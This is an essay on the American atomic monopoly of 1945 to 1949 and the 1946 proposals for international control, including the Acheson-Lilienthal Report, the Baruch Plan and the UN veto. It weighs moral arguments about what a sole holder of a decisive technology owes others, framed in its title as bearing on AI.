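# What a state with sole possession of a decisive technology owes others: the atomic control proposals of 1946 and their bearing on AI

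## The American atomic monopoly and the promise of international control

From the summer of 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A state that alone possesses a technology that can decide its conflicts with others is a sole holder, or monopolist. In 1946 the American government proposed that a new international body own or manage the atomic activities that could endanger world security, and inspect or license the rest. Once that system was working, the United States would give up its bombs. People at the time called such an arrangement international control. The Soviet Union answered with its own proposal, no agreement followed, and both countries continued their weapons programmes.

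Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied these years for lessons about artificial intelligence and other new technologies. They regard the episode as a rare case in which influential people in the United States seriously considered giving up its monopoly. How much those people thought they would be giving up depended on what the monopoly consisted of and how long they expected it to last.

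### What the monopoly consisted of

The fullest inventory of the American monopoly is in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a plan for international control that a board of consultants drew up for the State Department in March 1946. The board listed the finished bombs, the stocks of bomb material, the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and the supplies of ore. It also counted knowledge, from pure theory to the know-how that people acquire only by making the weapons.

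The scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, made it hard to copy. Its commander reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) that about 79,000 people worked at the Tennessee site alone, 32,000 of them still building it. Another 6,500 ran Hanford, and some 6,100 worked at Los Alamos. He expected to have spent $1.95 billion by the end of June 1945. In early 1946, American military planners wrote in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* that the "secret" of the bomb lay more in engineering, management and precision manufacture than in physics.

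The plants mattered more than the bomb designs because bomb material was scarce. An atomic explosion needs a minimum quantity, the critical mass, of a substance whose atoms split when a neutron hits them and release more neutrons. Engineers in 1945 had two such substances, both obtained from uranium. One is uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of the natural metal. Chemical processes can't separate it because it behaves chemically just like the rest, so the Oak Ridge plants had to exploit a tiny difference in weight, for instance by pumping uranium gas through porous membranes or by bending streams of charged atoms in a magnetic field. The other is plutonium, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. At Hanford, the uranium stayed in the reactor for about three months before chemists could separate out the plutonium.

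A very large plant produces only a small amount of uranium or plutonium for bombs, and does so slowly. In April 1945 Groves expected the first uranium bomb around 1 August, a second before the end of the year, and later ones about sixty days apart. He hoped for a plutonium bomb every ten days from late August if the work went well. The Joint Chiefs concluded that any nation that produced atomic energy for industry would be a short step from producing bombs. The plans of 1946 therefore dealt mainly with mines and factories.

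Despite these production facilities, the United States had few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count. The table compares it with a higher series still in circulation, from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of historical statistics. The official figures are preferable because they are based on the government's own weapons records.

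| Year | Bombs, official count | Combined yield (kilotons of TNT) | Higher series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |

In 1946, the year the United States offered international control, its arsenal grew from two bombs to nine. That was a small force for a major war, though the Joint Chiefs judged that relatively few bombs could kill millions of people if they reached their targets. The large increases came in 1948 and 1949, after the negotiations had stalled.

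### The partners, and the attempt to corner uranium

According to the Acheson-Lilienthal board, the United States shared the supply of ore, the theory and some of the know-how with Britain and Canada, but not the plants or the weapons. The partnership rested on the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in August 1943. As Groves summarised it, neither country would ever use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or pass information to anyone else. Britain also gave up any commercial interest beyond what the American president considered fair. The agreement formally allowed Britain to forbid the use of the bomb, but the Americans had the bombs, and they largely ended the collaboration in 1946.

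The most ambitious Anglo-American venture was an attempt to buy control of the world's uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explained that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so a state without it can have no bomb programme. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, with $25 million to spend, half from each country. Its main target was the Belgian Congo, whose deposits were by far the richest then known. Groves dated the agreement with Belgium to September 1944; the Nuclear Museum dates it to 1945 and describes the wider aim as denying ore to the Soviet Union and other countries. The Belgians sold a large quantity for immediate export and accepted controls on the rest for ten more years. The Americans and British also sought thorium, a metal from which a reactor can make bomb material, from Brazil,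 the Netherlands and the Indian state of Travancore.

Groves (1945) reported on 3 December that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of uranium output from the countries then producing it, and about 65 per cent of the world's thorium. According to the same letter, the group had a much weaker hold on future uranium supplies. It controlled only 35 per cent of the large, low-grade deposits that a country might work if it ignored the cost, and the rest lay in Russia and Argentina. Groves judged Russian ore far inferior and thought it probably unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", but a government that badly wanted a bomb might well disregard them.

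A rival also needed relatively little material. Groves put the minimum working stock for an atomic project at about 100 tons of uranium and thorium, and American troops had captured some 1,100 tons of uranium material in Germany that spring. He conceded that the Trust could never acquire all the world's supply. At a meeting that December, he pointed to a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium, according to minutes published by the State Department. The purchases could delay a Soviet bomb and make it more expensive, but they could not prevent one.

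### How long the monopoly would last

The officials who estimated how long the monopoly would last all expected it to end, but they disagreed about whether that would take four years or twenty.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who directed American wartime research, gave the shortest forecast. In September 1944 they warned the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years. According to a history by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, they estimated three or four years for the Soviet Union. When Stimson briefed Truman on 25 April, he wrote in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not keep it indefinitely. On 11 September, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*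 (1945), which urged a direct approach to Moscow, he estimated a minimum of four years and a maximum of twenty. His successor, Patterson, attributed this range in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* to the scientists, industrialists and Army officers closest to the work, who assumed that the Russians would get no American help.

The Acheson-Lilienthal board expected a profound change within five to twenty years. The Joint Chiefs, who had consulted Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, leaned towards the longer estimate. They thought a great power starting from what was then public knowledge would need five to seven years to develop atomic bombs if the leading industrial nations sold it specialised equipment, and fifteen to twenty if they did not.

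The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Bush and Conant had come closest to predicting the date, and if anything their forecast was too early. The test came just short of Stimson's four-year minimum and more than a decade before the date implied by the Joint Chiefs' estimate for an unaided Soviet programme. It surprised most American intelligence and military planners, as Zaidi and Dafoe note. The forecasters deserve some allowance, since the Soviet programme was not unaided in the sense Patterson's experts meant. Groves had reported in April 1945 that Soviet espionage groups had been trying to get details of the project since early 1943. It is hard to judge how much time stolen information saves. The Acheson-Lilienthal board thought that if the United States openly disclosed its theoretical knowledge, a rival might gain a year or so, or nothing significant.

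How people valued the American offer depended on these numbers. The board argued that the monopoly was going to end anyway, so international control would only bring the end forward. But the United States would be giving up much more for lasting security if its lead was twenty years rather than four. Patterson tried to get round the disagreement by reasoning, in effect, that even twenty years was a short time in the life of a nation, so policy should start from the certainty that the monopoly would end.

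### The public commitment

Truman committed himself early to seeking international control. In a message to Congress on 3 October 1945, he said that the hope of civilisation lay in international arrangements to renounce the bomb, if possible (Truman Library, 1945). He said he would open discussions with Britain and Canada, and then with other nations, but not about how to manufacture the weapon.

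The first discussions took place in Washington six weeks later. On 15 November Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration (Truman Library 1945). They stated that no adequate military defence against atomic weapons existed and that no single nation could monopolise their use. The whole civilised world was responsible for finding a solution, they said, but their own progress required them to take the initiative. They offered to exchange basic science with any nation that would do the same. They would share industrial knowledge only once "effective enforceable safeguards" against military use were possible, because the methods for making power and the methods for making bombs are largely the same.

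The condition was hard to meet, as the three leaders had partly acknowledged earlier in the same declaration, when they conceded that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee against a nation bent on aggression. A few weeks later, the Joint Chiefs could see no realistic system of inspection that would work, although they wanted the government to keep looking for one. A sceptical listener in Moscow could have concluded that the Americans might never have to keep their promise to share.

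The declaration also called for a United Nations commission whose work would proceed by stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. Truman, Attlee and King suggested that the first stage be an exchange of scientists and scientific information, and the second be full knowledge of the world's raw materials. Yet eighteen days later Groves sent in his uranium survey and asked that it stay secret even from citizens of the Trust's own countries. The Joint Chiefs advised against exchanging any information on raw materials for the present. The Chiefs also noticed that nobody had clearly fixed the order of the stages.

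The Soviet Union had no part in the November declaration. The American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, took the proposal to Moscow in December, where he met the Soviet and British foreign ministers, Vyacheslav Molotov and Ernest Bevin. They agreed on the commission's tasks but argued over who would control it. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) shows that Byrnes conceded on 23 December that the commission would report to the Security Council, the UN body responsible for peace and security, instead of to the General Assembly, where every member has a seat. Molotov also wanted the commission to work under the Council's direction. Byrnes feared that this would paralyse it, and Bevin suggested letting the Council send instructions only on security matters. The *Incoming Message to CINCAFPAC [MacArthur] from Washington (War)* (1945), a cable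 with the text of the final communiqué, has a version close to Bevin's, in which the Council would direct the commission on security matters and the commission would be accountable to it.

The General Assembly adopted the Moscow text on 24 January 1946 as its first resolution, by 47 votes to none, with four members not voting. It thereby created the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), with one representative from each of the eleven states on the Security Council and one from Canada whenever Canada was not among them. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission* asked it for specific proposals on four matters:

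- the exchange of basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
- control of atomic energy to the extent necessary to keep its use peaceful;
- the elimination of atomic weapons, and other weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- effective safeguards, by inspection and other means, to protect states that complied against those that cheated.

The commission could only recommend. Its recommendations went to a Council in which five states had a veto.

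### How the veto worked

The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Charter's voting rule, reproduces the wording then in force. Security Council decisions required seven of eleven votes. On anything except procedure, the seven had to include all five permanent members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any of the five could therefore defeat such a proposal by voting against it, even if the other ten members supported it. A party to a dispute had to abstain when the Council voted on settling it peacefully, but not when the Council voted on sanctions or force, so a permanent member could block sanctions or force against itself.

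Permanent members of the Security Council could not veto procedural motions. On 10 July 1946 the Soviet delegate voted against letting Canada join a discussion of the UNAEC's first report. The motion still passed, by nine votes to one, because the Council treated it as procedural over his objection.

Punishing a violator was not a procedural matter under the UN Charter, so any permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The Joint Chiefs had seen this difficulty before the UNAEC first met. They wrote that if inspectors uncovered a violation, the veto would probably prevent the United Nations from imposing sanctions. The other nations would then have to agree on action among themselves, and the UN system would already have broken down.

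By this point the American government had obligations to several parties, or talked as if it did. It had promised Britain a say over the use of the bomb. It had joined the Soviet Union in sponsoring a plan to eliminate atomic weapons from all national armaments, while its own military advisers insisted that it take no step that would endanger American security. Most of the states that voted for the resolution had no prospect of building a bomb, though they might well suffer from a war between states that could.

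## Moral arguments about what a sole holder owes

### What American officials said they owed

The officials who made American atomic policy said several times that the bomb put their country under an obligation. They gave different reasons for this obligation and said little about what it required.

On 25 April 1945, at Truman's first full briefing on the bomb, Stimson told him that American leadership in the war and in developing the weapon had placed "a certain moral responsibility upon us which we cannot shirk". If the United States did shirk it, he argued, the country would share heavily in the blame for any disaster to civilisation that the bomb helped to cause. *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) prints the memorandum he brought to the meeting. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, notes that the meeting took no more than 45 minutes, and doubts that anyone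 could have absorbed so much surprising information in that time.

Stimson said that whether to share the weapon, and on what terms, was a primary question of foreign relations, but he did not answer it. The responsibility he had in mind concerned control of the bomb after the war and did not require the United States to refrain from using it on Japan. In the 1947 article he recalled never hearing Roosevelt or any other responsible member of the government suggest ruling out atomic energy as a weapon of war.

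In a speech in New York's Central Park on 27 October 1945, Truman said, according to Time magazine, that American possession of the bomb threatened no nation. He said Americans regarded this new power of destruction as "a sacred trust", and that thoughtful people everywhere knew Americans loved peace and so would not violate it. He hoped that the world would one day outlaw atomic weapons. *Collective Security*, a newspaper report from January 1947, reports that he added that the United States sought no monopoly in atomic energy and asked only for sufficient safeguards against military use.

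Bernard Baruch, a financier, represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In the speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the commission that his country recognised "the heavy obligations upon us arising from our possession" of the means to make the bomb. He promised that it would contribute fully to international control. But the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the nations had agreed on an adequate control system, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violators.

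Stimson's memorandum is the best evidence that anyone in the government believed the United States had a duty to other countries, because he wrote it in secret for a single reader, whereas Truman and Baruch were addressing audiences they wanted to win over. Some listeners did not see Baruch's offer as fulfilling a duty. The Living Church, an American church magazine, called it "most generous", and a state can be generous only with what it does not already owe. Deciding whether the offer was generous or owed requires a reason why a sole holder would owe foreigners anything, and philosophers and lawyers have given at least four.

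### Trusteeship

The idea that power over others is a trust has a classic statement in a speech about India. In 1783 the House of Commons was debating a bill to reform the East India Company, a trading company that commanded sixty thousand soldiers and ruled some thirty million people. Burke, in *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, conceded that the Company had valid charters and had paid for them. He then argued as follows:

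1. People are naturally equal, so any political power over them, and any privilege that excludes them, is artificial and takes something away from that equality.
2. Whoever holds such a power must therefore use it, in the end, for the benefit of the people under it. The power is a trust.
3. A trustee has to account for what he does, and the trust ends if he departs substantially from its purpose.

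Burke concluded that the East India Company had to answer to Parliament, and that Parliament could take away the Company's powers. By the same reasoning, the United States could hold its bombs only for the benefit of everyone whose lives depended on how it used them, and it owed those people an account of what it did.

Truman used the word "trust" and offered the American record in two world wars as a reason for confidence, but no foreigner could demand an explanation from him or end the arrangement. Burke thought it "of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable". By that standard, self-restraint is not enough to discharge the duty, though it would be if a trustee needed only good intentions.

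Burke could say that the East India Company owed an account to Parliament because Parliament had granted its charter, but nobody granted the United States its bombs. His argument still partly applies, because he held that even rulers who seemed to owe their power to no human being held it in trust. In his view, the trust follows from having power over people, not from a grant. This gives a monopolist a reason to give an account, but leaves open where and to whom.

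The lawyer Eyal Benvenisti argues that governments owe something to foreigners. His *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) compares a modern state to a family with a small flat in a crowded tower block and nowhere else to live. His summary for *AJIL Symposium* (2013) gives three reasons for the obligation. Peoples cannot direct their own lives if they have no say in decisions made abroad that shape those lives. All individuals have equal moral worth, so governments must justify treating foreigners differently. And the earth belongs to everyone, yet every state has exclusive use of a part of it.

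Benvenisti deliberately kept the resulting duties small. A government must consider the interests of foreigners whom its policies affect, give them a voice in its decisions, and accommodate them when doing so requires no sacrifice. In a catastrophe it may have to make some sacrifice. It may still put its own citizens first. These duties apply whether or not other states reciprocate, though a government may consider a lack of reciprocity when it decides what to do. A monopolist that accepted these duties would have to listen to foreigners and explain its decisions, but it would not have to hand over its weapons.

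The law has moved a little in this direction. Benvenisti (2026) notes in *Trustees of Humanity* that the International Court of Justice used that phrase in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The court was discussing what the living owe to later generations, so the opinion only indirectly supports a duty about weapons.

A more damaging complaint from critics is that empires have always described their power as a trust. Benvenisti (2015), who uses the term himself, lists some of the evidence in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that a state owes another in real need whatever it owes itself, so long as it does not neglect its own people, but also that Europeans could lawfully settle land for which "savages" had no particular need. The powers that divided Africa at Berlin in 1885 professed concern for the welfare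 of its inhabitants. The League of Nations then placed former enemy colonies under foreign rule, and its Covenant called the well-being of their peoples "a sacred trust of civilisation", almost the same phrase Truman used.

Benvenisti replied that people should treat a trustee as suspect by default. The trustee has to prove that it serves their interests, and others have to monitor it. He preferred "trusteeship" to gentler words such as "stewardship" because the history of trusteeship puts people on their guard. His reply is a good defence of the concept, but it does little to defend Truman's speech, in which Truman asked the world for the kind of confidence that Benvenisti thinks nobody owes a trustee.

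### Non-domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked, even if he never does. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power.

Suppose that a people is unfree when another state can interfere in its choices at will, and that the only state with a decisive weapon can do so whatever its intentions. If peoples have a claim to be free in this sense, the holder owes them more than good behaviour. It must either give up the power or accept a check that it can't remove at will. On this view, Truman's promise would not have met the obligation, even if it was entirely sincere.

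How far the United States dominated other states in 1946 is open to dispute. It had so few bombs that it could hardly dictate to a state with an army and territory as large as the Soviet Union's. It had more power over small states, and its power over all states grew with its stockpile. The moral claim against domination is presumably stronger where the domination is greater.

According to Gädeke's *The Domination of States* (2016), Pettit limits the claim to states that represent their people, either through popular control or at least by governing without oppression. He thinks it would be madness to protect a murderous regime from outside power. Stalin's government, the one most likely to challenge the American position, would fail his test.

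Gädeke thinks Pettit draws the line in the wrong place. She imagines a small dictatorship under the power of a much stronger neighbour. Guerrillas overthrow the dictator and set out to build a free state, but they can do so only in ways that the neighbour likes or doesn't mind. Even under the dictator, the people had kept the power to take over their state and remake it, and the neighbour's position had limited that power all along. Dominating a state therefore means dominating its people, whoever governs them. She also rejects the idea that outside domination might be worth accepting for the freedom it could bring to individuals. Someone would have to judge whether the benefits were large enough, and a dominant state that made the judgement alone would already be exercising unchecked power. She accepts that interference can be justified if it takes place under common institutions. Her argument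 is especially strong for atomic weapons, because a bomb on a Soviet city would have killed its residents and not only the men who ruled them.

It is harder to say how a holder could satisfy the claim. Wood argues in *Republican International Relations* that non-domination between states might require either that all states have equal power or that all join under a global sovereign that protects the weak. For atomic weapons, equality would mean letting more countries build bombs, and if only two or three succeeded, they would jointly dominate the rest. A global authority strong enough to restrain the United States might dominate everybody. A holder could fairly say that it can't be obliged to create an arrangement nobody knows how to build.

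Partial checks are still possible and may be worth having. Britain's right of consent under the Quebec Agreement was formally an outside check, but it was weak in practice.

### Responsibility for the danger

Burke also said in passing that if Parliament was "the very cause of the evil" in India, it had a special duty to put things right. Stimson's memorandum rests partly on the same idea, that whoever creates a danger should be the one to reduce it. On this argument, the United States had to act because it had created the atomic danger.

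An American official could object that somebody would have built the bomb anyway. Stimson recalled that in 1941 and 1942 he and his colleagues believed the Germans were ahead. In his memorandum, he predicted that scientists would find easier and cheaper ways to make bombs, so that small nations or even groups might one day build them. On this view, the danger came from physics, and the Americans were only the first to build the bomb.

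Being the first to use the bomb still mattered, because it set an example. Soon after the attacks on Japan, Bishop G. Bromley Oxnam and the lawyer John Foster Dulles spoke for the Federal Council of Churches, which represented many large American Protestant churches. Time's *Doubts & Fears* quotes their warning that if a professedly Christian nation felt free to use atomic energy in this way, "men elsewhere will accept that verdict".

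*Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), by the political theorist Robert Goodin, offers a way to do without the claim about causes. Goodin argued that our special duties to particular people come from their vulnerability to us. Parents have duties to their children, and doctors to their patients, because what happens to the child or patient depends so heavily on them. The duty grows stronger as the dependence increases, regardless of who caused the dependence. In 1945 the safety of most peoples from atomic attack depended more on American decisions than on those of any other state. Baruch derived the obligation from possession, so his version is closer to Goodin's than to Burke's.

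A duty to protect people does not settle how to protect them. In April 1945 Groves told Stimson that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, its future would be much safer and the chances of world peace much greater. A reader of Goodin who believed Groves could conclude that the United States had a duty to keep its monopoly. Some Americans went further and argued for preventive war. The best answer is that people vulnerable to a future Soviet bomb were already vulnerable to an American one, so a monopoly would protect them from only one of the two, and only while it lasted.

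*Special Responsibilities* (2012), by Mlada Bukovansky and five other scholars of international relations, connects this kind of duty with the position of great powers. States are equal in law but very unequal in strength, and they argue that international society manages this mismatch by giving some states responsibilities that others do not have, often together with privileges. The permanent members of the Security Council, with their vetoes, are the standard example. Other states have to accept the arrangement, and they often dispute it, so strength alone does not create such a responsibility.

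If that is right, the United States could not become the world's atomic guardian by declaring itself one in Central Park. Other states came closest to granting it that role when the General Assembly voted to create the UNAEC, on which the Soviet Union also had a seat.

### Fairness

The bomb drew on science from many countries. As Stimson wrote, uranium was first split experimentally in Germany in 1938, and he noted in his April memorandum that scientists in many countries knew parts of the process. Enrico Fermi, one of the four physicists who advised Stimson's committee on the bomb, had emigrated from Italy.

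In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle that when people sustain a joint enterprise by accepting limits on what they do, those who benefit owe it to the others to accept the same limits. Before the war, physicists published their results openly and expected others to do the same. The United States used those results and then kept its own results secret, so Hart's principle can be used to argue that it owed something in return.

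But the physicists attached no conditions when they published, and any government could have read the same journals. The United States added the money and engineering that turned the science into a weapon. A country that learns from foreign science does not thereby owe foreigners its factories. The principle also gives countries that produced physicists, Germany among them, a stronger claim than countries that produced none, although a bomb would be just as deadly to both.

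Fairness supports a modest claim to the return of basic science and to some share in its peaceful uses. The joint declaration of November 1945 came close to meeting that claim when it offered scientific exchange. Fairness is the weakest of the four grounds for a duty to give up a weapon, though it may be the most natural ground for a duty to share medicine or energy.

### The duty to one's own citizens

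Many people would say that these arguments get a government's job wrong. George Kennan, the diplomat who shaped the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, argued in *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985) that a government is an agent whose primary obligation is to the interests of the society it represents. The idea has a long history in law. Benvenisti cites a 1905 ruling by a French-Venezuelan claims commission that a government's "first duty was to itself" and that its own preservation came before everything else.

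One argument for keeping an atomic monopoly is that citizens give a government its power so that it will protect them. The monopoly protects them, so on this view a government that gives it up for the sake of foreigners is giving away something that isn't its own. This is a trusteeship argument with fewer beneficiaries, which is one reason it is hard for a believer in trusteeship to dismiss.

One reply to the argument that a government should put its citizens first is that an agent can't do for a client what the client has no right to do. An American could defend himself against a foreigner, but he could not threaten to kill the foreigner's family to win a trade dispute, and he can't authorise his government to do it for him. A government that puts its citizens first therefore still has some duties to outsiders. Another reply is that even if citizens come first, a monopoly that was soon to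 end would not protect Americans for long. Whether to trade it away then depends on how long it was expected to last and how good the deal was.

Realists, who hold that states in a world without a government must rely on their own power, would distrust the deal because they think promises fail and a lost advantage may not come back. Groves's memorandum contains the most attractive version of their position, because it presents the American lead as good for world peace as well as for the United States. But his conclusion depended on the condition that the United States "continues to lead", which nobody could guarantee. Both sides had supporters inside the project before the first test. In March 1945 Stimson described to Roosevelt one school of thought that favoured secret control by the countries that already had the project in hand, and another that favoured international control based on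 free science and free access.

The character of the Soviet government also mattered. In his memorandum of September 1945, Stimson recalled asking at the Potsdam conference that summer whether it could be safe to share the bomb with Russia while it was "still a police state". The worry is moral as well as strategic, because a state that helps a tyranny to arm shares the blame for what it then does to its neighbours and its own people.

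This objection is decisive against handing over bombs or instructions for making them. It is weaker against international control, which was meant to keep bombs from every government, including Stalin's. The danger was that international control might break down halfway. Baruch estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch. But once the basic information was widely known and an international body had set up plants in several countries, a government that seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A police state could also hide its preparations more easily than a country with a free press. American negotiators therefore had good reason to ask for more than a signed agreement.

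### The danger of going first

Thomas Hobbes explained the logic of such demands in *Leviathan* (1651). He considered an agreement that one party carries out now and the other later. If no power stands above them both, "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after", because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. The one who goes first may be delivering himself to an enemy, which Hobbes thought nobody could have a duty to do. Theorists now call this obstacle a commitment problem.

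Baruch made the same point from the holder's side. Before a country gives up any "winning weapons", he told the commission, "it must have more than words to reassure it". He said it needed a guarantee against atomic violators, against states that used other weapons, and perhaps against war itself. Taken literally, that demand would have postponed American disarmament for ever, since nobody can guarantee a world without war.

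Hobbes's argument applies to the rival as well. A Soviet government that let foreign inspectors into its mines and factories while the United States kept its bombs would also be performing first, and from a weaker position. Each side could cite Hobbes as a reason for the other to go first. So the argument can excuse a holder for refusing to disarm alone, but it can't justify a plan under which the rival takes all the early risks.

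Hobbes thought that some duties survive insecurity. His first law of nature is that everyone ought to seek peace, as far as he can hope to obtain it, and may turn to war only when he can't. His second is that a person should be willing to give up his freedom to do as he likes when others are willing too. Applied to states, these laws give the holder a duty to seek an arrangement in which neither side ever has to stake its survival on the other's word. The instruction to the UNAEC to work by stages rested on a similar idea.

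### What the churches asked

Some American Christians thought their country should go first in at least one respect. *Time* reported that Oxnam and Dulles protested against the first use of the bomb, then wrote warmly of the American "capacity for self-restraint" after Japan surrendered. The Federal Council of Churches appointed a commission of theologians under Robert Calhoun of Yale and published its report as *Atomic Warfare and the Christian Faith* (1946).

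Reinhold Niebuhr, the best-known American Protestant thinker of the day, wrote in a journal that April that the theologians had asked American Christians to repent of the "irresponsible use of the bomb without warning" and had suggested relief work for Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a token of guilt (*Editorial Note*, 1946). He thought people had received the idea well on the whole, although some Christians objected to expressing guilt towards an enemy. He replied that the United States had been obliged to defend justice without being righteous enough to do it.

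Unlike Stimson, Truman and Baruch, the commission put forward a duty of repair to the people the bombs had hurt. This duty does not depend on Soviet conduct, but it does little to protect anyone from future bombs.

By April 1946 Niebuhr thought that tension with Russia had made it politically impossible to turn the atomic secret over to the United Nations. He wrote that the only alternative left was for the United States to make a solemn covenant never to use the bomb first, and to destroy its stockpile as proof of good faith. Various organisations and Hanson Baldwin, the military critic of the *New York Times*, had taken up the idea of a covenant. He reminded his readers that, however irresponsible the Russians might seem, possession of the bomb gave Americans a tremendous advantage in security.

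A promise not to strike first is only words, as Hobbes would have said. Niebuhr evidently saw this, since he also asked the United States to destroy its bombs. That would have been a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because the country would have kept its plants and laboratories and could have rebuilt its small stock. For the same reason, the offer might not have impressed a suspicious Soviet government. Niebuhr was not optimistic about such schemes. In *The Atomic Issue*, an essay that the magazine *Providence* republished in 2020, he reported "with something like dismay" that neither abolishing war nor abolishing the use of the bomb would be easy.

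### Six candidate duties

These arguments give different reasons why a sole holder owes anything, but together they suggest six duties specific enough to compare with what governments offered and did.

1. **Disclosure:** tell others enough about the technology and its dangers for them to judge the holder's proposals.
2. **No coercion:** do not use the technology, or the threat of it, to extract concessions.
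3. **A reasonable offer:** propose terms that a rival could accept without staking its survival on the holder's goodwill.
4. **Outside checks:** let someone else review, and where possible block, what the holder does with the technology.
5. **Shared benefits:** give other countries access to the peaceful uses.
6. **Promises to partners:** keep the agreements made with the countries that helped.

Trusteeship, at least in Burke's demanding form, supports all six. Non-domination bears most directly on coercion and outside checks. Goodin's principle gives a reason to make a serious offer, and fairness gives a reason to share benefits and honour partners' claims.

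A rival's refusal to reciprocate weakens some of these duties much more than others. It hardly affects the duty to keep promises to partners. The United States owed Britain whatever it had promised, and only Britain's own conduct or a change in the agreement could release it. The duty not to coerce also survives, because a state that declines to sign a treaty has attacked no one, and its refusal does not give the holder a right to threaten it. Self-defence against an actual attack is a different matter, and even the churches' position later left room for it. Time's *How About the Bomb* reports that a Federal Council commission of clergy and laymen thought an atomic response could be justified if an enemy used atomic weapons against the United States or its friends.

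Before other governments agree to anything, a sole holder owes them a rough account of what the technology can do and how the controls would work, because they can't weigh an offer of control without it. Baruch accepted this when he promised the information needed for "a reasonable understanding" of the American proposals, but he made further disclosures wait for a ratified treaty. The holder does not owe manufacturing methods to a rival that rejects all controls, because sharing them would add to the danger that the duty to disclose is meant to reduce.

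The holder can make a reasonable offer without knowing whether its rival will reciprocate, because the offer commits the holder to act only if the rival accepts. A refusal may relieve the holder of carrying out its side, but it does not show that the offer was reasonable, and the holder is a poor judge of that. A rough test is whether the holder would have accepted the same terms, carried out in the same order, if the rival had had the bombs. After a refusal, the holder should at least be willing to ask what was wrong with the terms and try again.

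A holder's duty to share benefits depends on what it would share and with whom. Baruch's plan distinguished radioactive tracers, which hospitals and laboratories could use fairly safely, from plants that could produce bomb material. Whatever the Soviet Union did, a holder could supply tracers to countries with no weapons programme with little loss to itself, and Benvenisti's minimal duties seem to require it. But the holder can insist on safeguards when sharing reactors that yield bomb material.

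A rival's refusal weakens the duty to accept outside checks more than it weakens the other duties. If an international body could stop American production but had no access to Soviet plants, the United States would be performing first in just the way Hobbes warned against. It could still accept lesser checks, such as explaining its policy to an international commission and answering questions, or giving allies a real say over the bomb's use. These would meet most of what Benvenisti asks, but they would not satisfy Pettit, because the Soviet people would remain subject to a power that neither they nor anyone acting for them could block.

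## Proposals to approach the Soviet Union directly, 1944 to 1945

Several scientists and officials wanted the American government to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb privately and offer to negotiate. The earliest proposal came more than a year before the first bomb existed. These proposals concern two possible duties of a sole holder, to disclose and to make a reasonable offer, at a time when fulfilling them would have required the least sacrifice.

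### Bohr's proposal and the refusal at Hyde Park

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the Anglo-American project when he reached England. According to an account in The New York Review of Books, he had close friends among Soviet physicists and was certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood. He also expected that by 1953 or 1963 other nations would find it easier to repeat the Manhattan Project's work, and he knew that far more powerful thermonuclear bombs might be possible.

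Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944) warned that the weapon would change relations and competition between nations. Bohr's central argument, in a memorandum for Roosevelt that he later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), was that without an agreement on control, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he wanted the United States to inform the Soviet Union of the project and start negotiating. He thought Moscow would welcome an approach that shut no nation out of the industrial uses.

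Bohr's argument depended on timing. A government that tells an ally about a weapon before it works is confiding in it, but the same news sounds like a threat after the government has used the weapon to destroy a city. Bohr was much vaguer about how control would work, and said nothing specific about stages, verification or what would happen to existing plants. In March 1945 he added that an international body would need access to all large technical works, civilian and military. That would have been a great deal to ask of both Stalin's government and American companies.

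Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), a short note that used the British code name for the project, they refused to inform the world about it to seek an international agreement. They agreed to keep collaborating after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

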